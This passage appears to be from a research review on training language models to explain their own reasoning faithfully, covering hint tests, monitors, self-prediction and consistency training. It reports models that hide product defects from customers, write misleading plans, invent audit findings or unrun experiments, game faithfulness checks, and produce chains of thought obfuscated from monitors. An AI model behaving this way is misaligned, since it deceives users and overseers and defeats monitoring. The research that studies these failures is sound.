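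Anwar and colleagues also cut chains of thought short to measure how much the text influenced the output. Influence rose in the programming case and in a model that had learned to hide product defects from customers. It didn't rise on three sets of harmful requests, even though monitors got better at predicting a DeepSeek model's responses to them. On one set, a monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. The researchers attribute part of this improvement to fewer misleading plans, in which the model writes that it will comply with a harmful request and then doesn't. Belief-matching can therefore improve while an intervention measure stays the same.

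*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports a similar split under ordinary training for correct answers. Such training can raise monitorability, but higher monitorability often goes with answers that depend less on the written reasoning. The paper measures this dependence by attention, the weight a network gives to earlier tokens, which is weaker evidence of influence than changing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

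### Explaining odd behaviour in everyday use

Planted cues make the cause of an answer easy to establish, but they cover very little of what models do. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, described a way to study behaviour that nobody planted:

1. Sample 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
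2. Have an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flag behaviour that seems unexpected.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, rerunning the model each time to see how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have another model judge how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but it returns values from 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

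The same pipeline found a chain of thought that was wrong about the cause of the model's choice. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

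Each investigation produces an explanation and up to four claims, each saying that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. These labels come from rerunning the model, so they don't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing. The researchers don't assume that the explanations themselves are correct.

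The researchers first used the claims to test tools that interpret activations, including natural language autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct activations. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated whether each claim about Gemma was true. Its score is the chance that it rates a random true claim above a random false one. It scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and 0.808 with the autoencoder's descriptions added. Adding the descriptions lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

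### Better claims, but not always better explanations

Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models to answer yes or no to such claims about themselves. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from Claude's investigations and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from its own investigations. This is intervention training, since each label records what happened when the prompt changed.

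The training generalised well. On new investigations, including some from a different source of prompts, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8 on the same score. They also improved on hints, which their training hadn't targeted. The table gives their approximate accuracy when asked whether removing a hint would change their answer, where guessing would give 50%.

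| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8, from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, cues in exam questions | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cues in exam questions | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The improvement doesn't seem to come from the models examining their own internal states. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. An earlier study by Belinda Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction with these two models, but only on hints. The August researchers suggest that the effect may be fragile or may need more data to appear on varied behaviour.

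In separate runs, the researchers trained the models to answer open questions such as "Why did you describe the range that way?" The training texts were the investigators' reports, which list the supposed causes and the experiments behind them. To test the models' explanations under the belief-matching standard, the researchers gave them to five reader models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and had the readers judge the same kind of claims.

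Before training, the explanations didn't help any reader. After training, they helped the weakest readers and hurt the strongest.

The researchers attribute this to confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The training texts probably encouraged such claims. The report on randomNum, written in Gemma's voice, states that with the names "a" and "b" Gemma identifies the range correctly about 97% of the time. The investigator had run the experiment behind that figure, but a model that learns this style produces similar statements about experiments nobody has run.

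The harm from a wrong claim depends on what the reader would have believed without it. Suppose explanations point to the right verdict on 65% of claims and readers always follow them. A reader who would have got 55% right from the transcript alone improves to 65%, while one who would have got 80% right drops to 65%. Real readers don't always follow explanations, but a reader who is more accurate alone still has more correct verdicts that a wrong explanation could overturn.

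Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations helped readers predict every model they tested. Their models mostly explained decisions about structured records, such as those of heart patients, whereas the models in the August test explained mistakes and oddities in open-ended conversations. The August test may also understate what the models learned. When an investigation had found a single clear trigger, trained models named it more often than untrained ones did. But the same pipeline produced both the training texts and the test, so the researchers treat that result as preliminary.

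The difference between judging a claim and giving an explanation also appears in a smaller study, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Cheah, Siegel and colleagues inserted a word into a question and trained models to say whether it had changed their answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the model's reports and the word's actual effect rose from about zero to 0.54. Yet when the same model explained its answers, it usually failed to mention the words that had affected them. The yes-or-no question names the possible cause, but to write an explanation the model has to find the cause among everything in the prompt.

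Cheah and colleagues had more success when they rewarded the explanation itself for mentioning an inserted word if and only if the word had changed the answer. The correlation between mention and influence reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but training on inserted words barely helped with users' opinions. They fixed the labels before training, so part of the gain may come from the models' answers drifting toward the old labels.

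### When the reward stops tracking its target

A measure that works well can stop working once training rewards it, because the model may find another way to score well. This is often called Goodhart's law, and it takes a different form under each standard.

Training a model to meet the belief-matching standard risks rewarding reports that persuade the reader without being accurate. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When they scored each investigation separately, the investigator learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better. Simulatability training is harder to exploit because it checks the reader's prediction against the model's real answer. But the model can still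 improve its score by becoming more predictable, as it did on two of Hase and Potts's question sets.

Under the intervention standard, a model may learn to produce the sign of faithfulness that the test checks for. Before explanation training, Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to a user's opinion in 1% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. After training, it did so in 84%. On an ordinary hint test, which keeps only such cases, this would be a large improvement. But the trained model also attributed its answer to the opinion in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made no difference. It had learned to mention opinions but could barely tell when they mattered. The reward that Cheah and colleagues used guards against this by also penalising false admissions.

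None of these studies rewarded a model when its report matched its internal state. A developer who did so would need a detector to read the activations, and training could then change the activations until the detector's output matched the report. If people supplied the labels instead, training might produce another human simulator, as in the vault example.

Rewards that have nothing to do with faithfulness can also damage a model's reported reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes how training a model only to produce safe-looking outputs can make its reasoning look safe too. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* gives an example in which a length penalty conflicted with the task of tracking coin flips, and the model resorted to abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with certainty.

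### Rewarding consistency

Pres and colleagues propose a more general target. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time, so it can't detect faults that show up only when answers are compared, such as agreeing with whatever opinion each user expresses. They would have developers train on groups of related inputs and maximise

E[ φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ) ]

where the x's are inputs, the y's are the model's outputs, and φ is 0 if the outputs are consistent with each other and −1 if they aren't. To apply this to a chain of thought, a developer would find the factor that the text calls decisive, change it in the prompt, and check that the answer changes as the text implies.

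Consistency training is attractive because the model's own behaviour supplies the training signal, so nobody has to know the correct explanation in advance. Pres and colleagues also argue that judging whether two answers fit together is easier than writing a good answer. They acknowledge that a model might avoid contradictions by saying very little, and recommend combining consistency with the usual rewards. They also cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training made some test models more sycophantic, so the training can make a bad habit more consistent.

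Suppose the model in the invented case has memorised that the answer is B. It writes, "I eliminated A, C and D, so the answer is B," and it still answers B when an investigator removes the note or changes it to name C. The report fits everything the model does in these tests, but the model did not eliminate any options. Like simulatability scores, consistency tests cover only the alterations that someone thought to try.

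Training can make a model's description of itself match its behavior by changing either one. If a model says that it ignores experts but it follows them, a developer can train it to say that it follows them or train it to ignore them. Pres and colleagues count both as uses of their method. Only the first makes the model better at describing itself, because the second changes the behavior to fit the old description.

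### The training studies compared

| Study | Standard trained | Standards tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumaran and colleagues, REMuL | Belief-matching: listeners reach the speaker's answer | Intervention: hints, cut text, inserted mistakes | Small average gains on all three |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues, hint reward | Intervention: mentioning hints | Intervention: hints, cut text, inserted mistakes | Many more mentions; less dependence on the text |
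| Hase and Potts | Belief-matching: a reader predicts answers to altered questions | Belief-matching: same and other kinds of alteration | Large gain on cues, about 2 points on related questions, no transfer between them |
| Anwar and colleagues | Belief-matching: text informative about the output, with the writer as reader | Belief-matching: outside monitors. Intervention: cut text | Monitors improved; influence of the text rose in two settings but not on harmful requests |
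| Cheah and colleagues, yes-or-no training | Intervention: saying whether an insertion mattered | Intervention: the same, and mentioning it in an explanation | Better verdicts; the explanations still left it out |
| Cheah and colleagues, explanation reward | Intervention: mentioning an insertion only if it mattered | Intervention: new questions and another kind of insertion | Carried over to new questions, hardly to the other kind |
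| Karvonen and colleagues, yes-or-no training | Intervention: judging whether an edit would change behaviour | Intervention: new investigations and hints | Substantial gains, with no sign of privileged access |
| Karvonen and colleagues, explanation training | Intervention: explanations based on reruns | Intervention: naming a hint only if it mattered. Belief-matching: five readers | Larger model improved on hints, smaller one didn't; weak readers gained and strong readers lost |
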